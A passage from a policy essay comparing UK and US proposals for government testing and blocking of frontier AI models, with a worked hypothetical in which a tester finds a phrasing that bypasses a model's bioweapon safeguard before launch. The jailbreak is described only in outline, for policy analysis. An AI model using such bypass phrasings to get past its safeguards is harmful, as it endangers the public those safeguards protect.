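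Britain's nearest equivalent is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, a government amendment of 19 October is meant to help ministers find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with consultation and more detailed rules to follow. Smith reads it more broadly, arguing that if an energy company or data centre relied on a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, and ministers could inspect the developer, require tests and impose sanctions if it refused.

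Even on that reading, the bill may leave out much of what UK AISI studies. A week before the amendment, Narayan told MPs that the government couldn't rely solely on AI companies to assess their own risks, but presented the bill as a way to protect essential services (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The bill might not cover a model that helps someone make a pathogen without attacking any computer network.

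In the United States, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). They differ in how far they go beyond that:

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
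- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people, and would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

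If a company needs approval in advance, as in the MONITOR Act, it can't get its way by ignoring the regulator, and the same is true under Canada's reform. But a slow or understaffed regulator would then hold up every advanced model, including the safe ones. The SAFE AI Act has a different timing problem, because most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and by then developers will have replaced today's models several times.

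None of the three is law. Any bill would need Trump's signature unless Congress overrode him, and he has resisted calls for new AI safety rules.

A law that lets officials block a dangerous model has to define "dangerous". *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), another American proposal, would have NIST, the national laboratories and several other agencies write a common hazard scale within six months, with required safeguards for each level. The scale would be modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories follow when handling germs. Fixing the levels in advance would make it harder for an administration to invent a reason to punish a company it disliked. Six months looks optimistic, though, because experts still disagree about how to measure how much a model adds to what an attacker could do without it.

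### A fault found ten days before release

To see what each kind of power would add, suppose a developer called Larkspur plans to release a model on 20 March. On 10 March, a government tester finds a way of phrasing requests that gets past the model's safeguard against biological weapons in eight tries out of ten. Larkspur can block that exact phrasing in two days, but rebuilding the safeguard to stop similar tricks would take 24 days, until 3 April.

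Larkspur earns $50 billion a year and expects the new model to add 5% to its revenue. Launching two weeks late would therefore cost it about $96 million:

$50,000 million × 0.05 × 14 ÷ 365 ≈ $96 million

Under voluntary access, the tester phones Larkspur's engineers on 10 March, and they block the phrasing by the 12th. The tester then finds that a slightly different version works. Larkspur thanks the tester, says it will rebuild the safeguard after the launch, and releases the model on time. In the system card, Larkspur mentions that government testers helped strengthen the model's protections.

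The test made the public somewhat safer, because the easiest attack no longer works. But Larkspur had no reason to give up $96 million. The access agreement may forbid the tester to publish, so no customer or legislator can object. The tester may not have asked for a delay. The arrangement can also fail before any testing, if Larkspur never sends the model or another government tells it not to.

Now suppose the law gives the tester the right to access the model, to publish, and to receive a reply within three days. The right of access may help most, because the tester could have had the model since January and found the fault while there was still time to rebuild the safeguard. If the fault appeared only in the final version, the tester would have to rely on the other two rights.

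Larkspur replies on 13 March that its monitors would catch anyone who used the method. The tester isn't satisfied, and on 16 March it announces that the model has a serious unrepaired fault, without giving the details. Larkspur's board now has to explain why it is going ahead. If someone later uses the fault to cause harm, the exchange is also evidence that the company knew about it.

Larkspur might or might not delay the launch if the tester announces the fault. Its customers may not care, because they want a model that writes good code and the fault mainly endangers other people. Attackers would also learn from the announcement that there is something to look for. If the tester has overestimated the danger, it will have damaged a launch for little reason, and Larkspur will be less forthcoming next time. Larkspur could also avoid a British right of access by skipping the British launch and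 selling the model elsewhere.

A regulator with the power to block releases could order Larkspur on 14 March not to release the model until the rebuilt safeguard passes a second test. If the fine for defying the order were $1.5 billion, Larkspur would expect to gain from defiance only if it put the chance of paying below about 6% ($96 million ÷ $1,500 million). An Indian official might have put the chance of a fine lower than that, but a company that had seen the regulator fine a competitor would not.

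Of the three arrangements, only this one can reliably outweigh the cost of the delay, but it also has the most ways to go wrong:

- The regulator has four days to decide whether one tester's result justifies stopping a product worth billions. Officials who fear being wrong may let it through.
- Larkspur can ask a court to suspend the order, and a judge who can't assess the science might agree.
- An administration could use the power in an unrelated quarrel, as the Pentagon used its purchasing power against Anthropic.
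- A British order stops sales in Britain. Someone in another country could still use the model to plan an attack on Britain, while British companies lose a tool that could help defend them.
- The order doesn't stop Larkspur's own staff from using the model internally.

The fourth problem would be much smaller for an American regulator, because most leading closed models come from American companies. Britain would gain more from guaranteed access, a right to publish, and an agreement that Washington will act on serious British findings. No such agreement exists, and the White House's treatment of UK AISI in September suggests one would be hard to get.

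It would be better to keep the testing in a separate body from whoever holds the power to block. Larkspur's engineers will speak more freely to a tester who can't punish them, although they will know that a serious finding goes to the regulator. American aviation divides the work this way, and its record shows the risk that the regulator will leave a warning unanswered for years.

A temporary hold would reduce that risk. The tester's finding could automatically delay the release by up to 14 days, after which Larkspur could go ahead unless the regulator published reasons for a longer block. The hold would last until 3 April, just long enough to rebuild the safeguard. A mistaken hold would cost Larkspur at most $96 million, and the model would no longer be released on the original date if the regulator did nothing. The law would have to limit how often the tester could impose holds, or a cautious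 institute might delay every launch.
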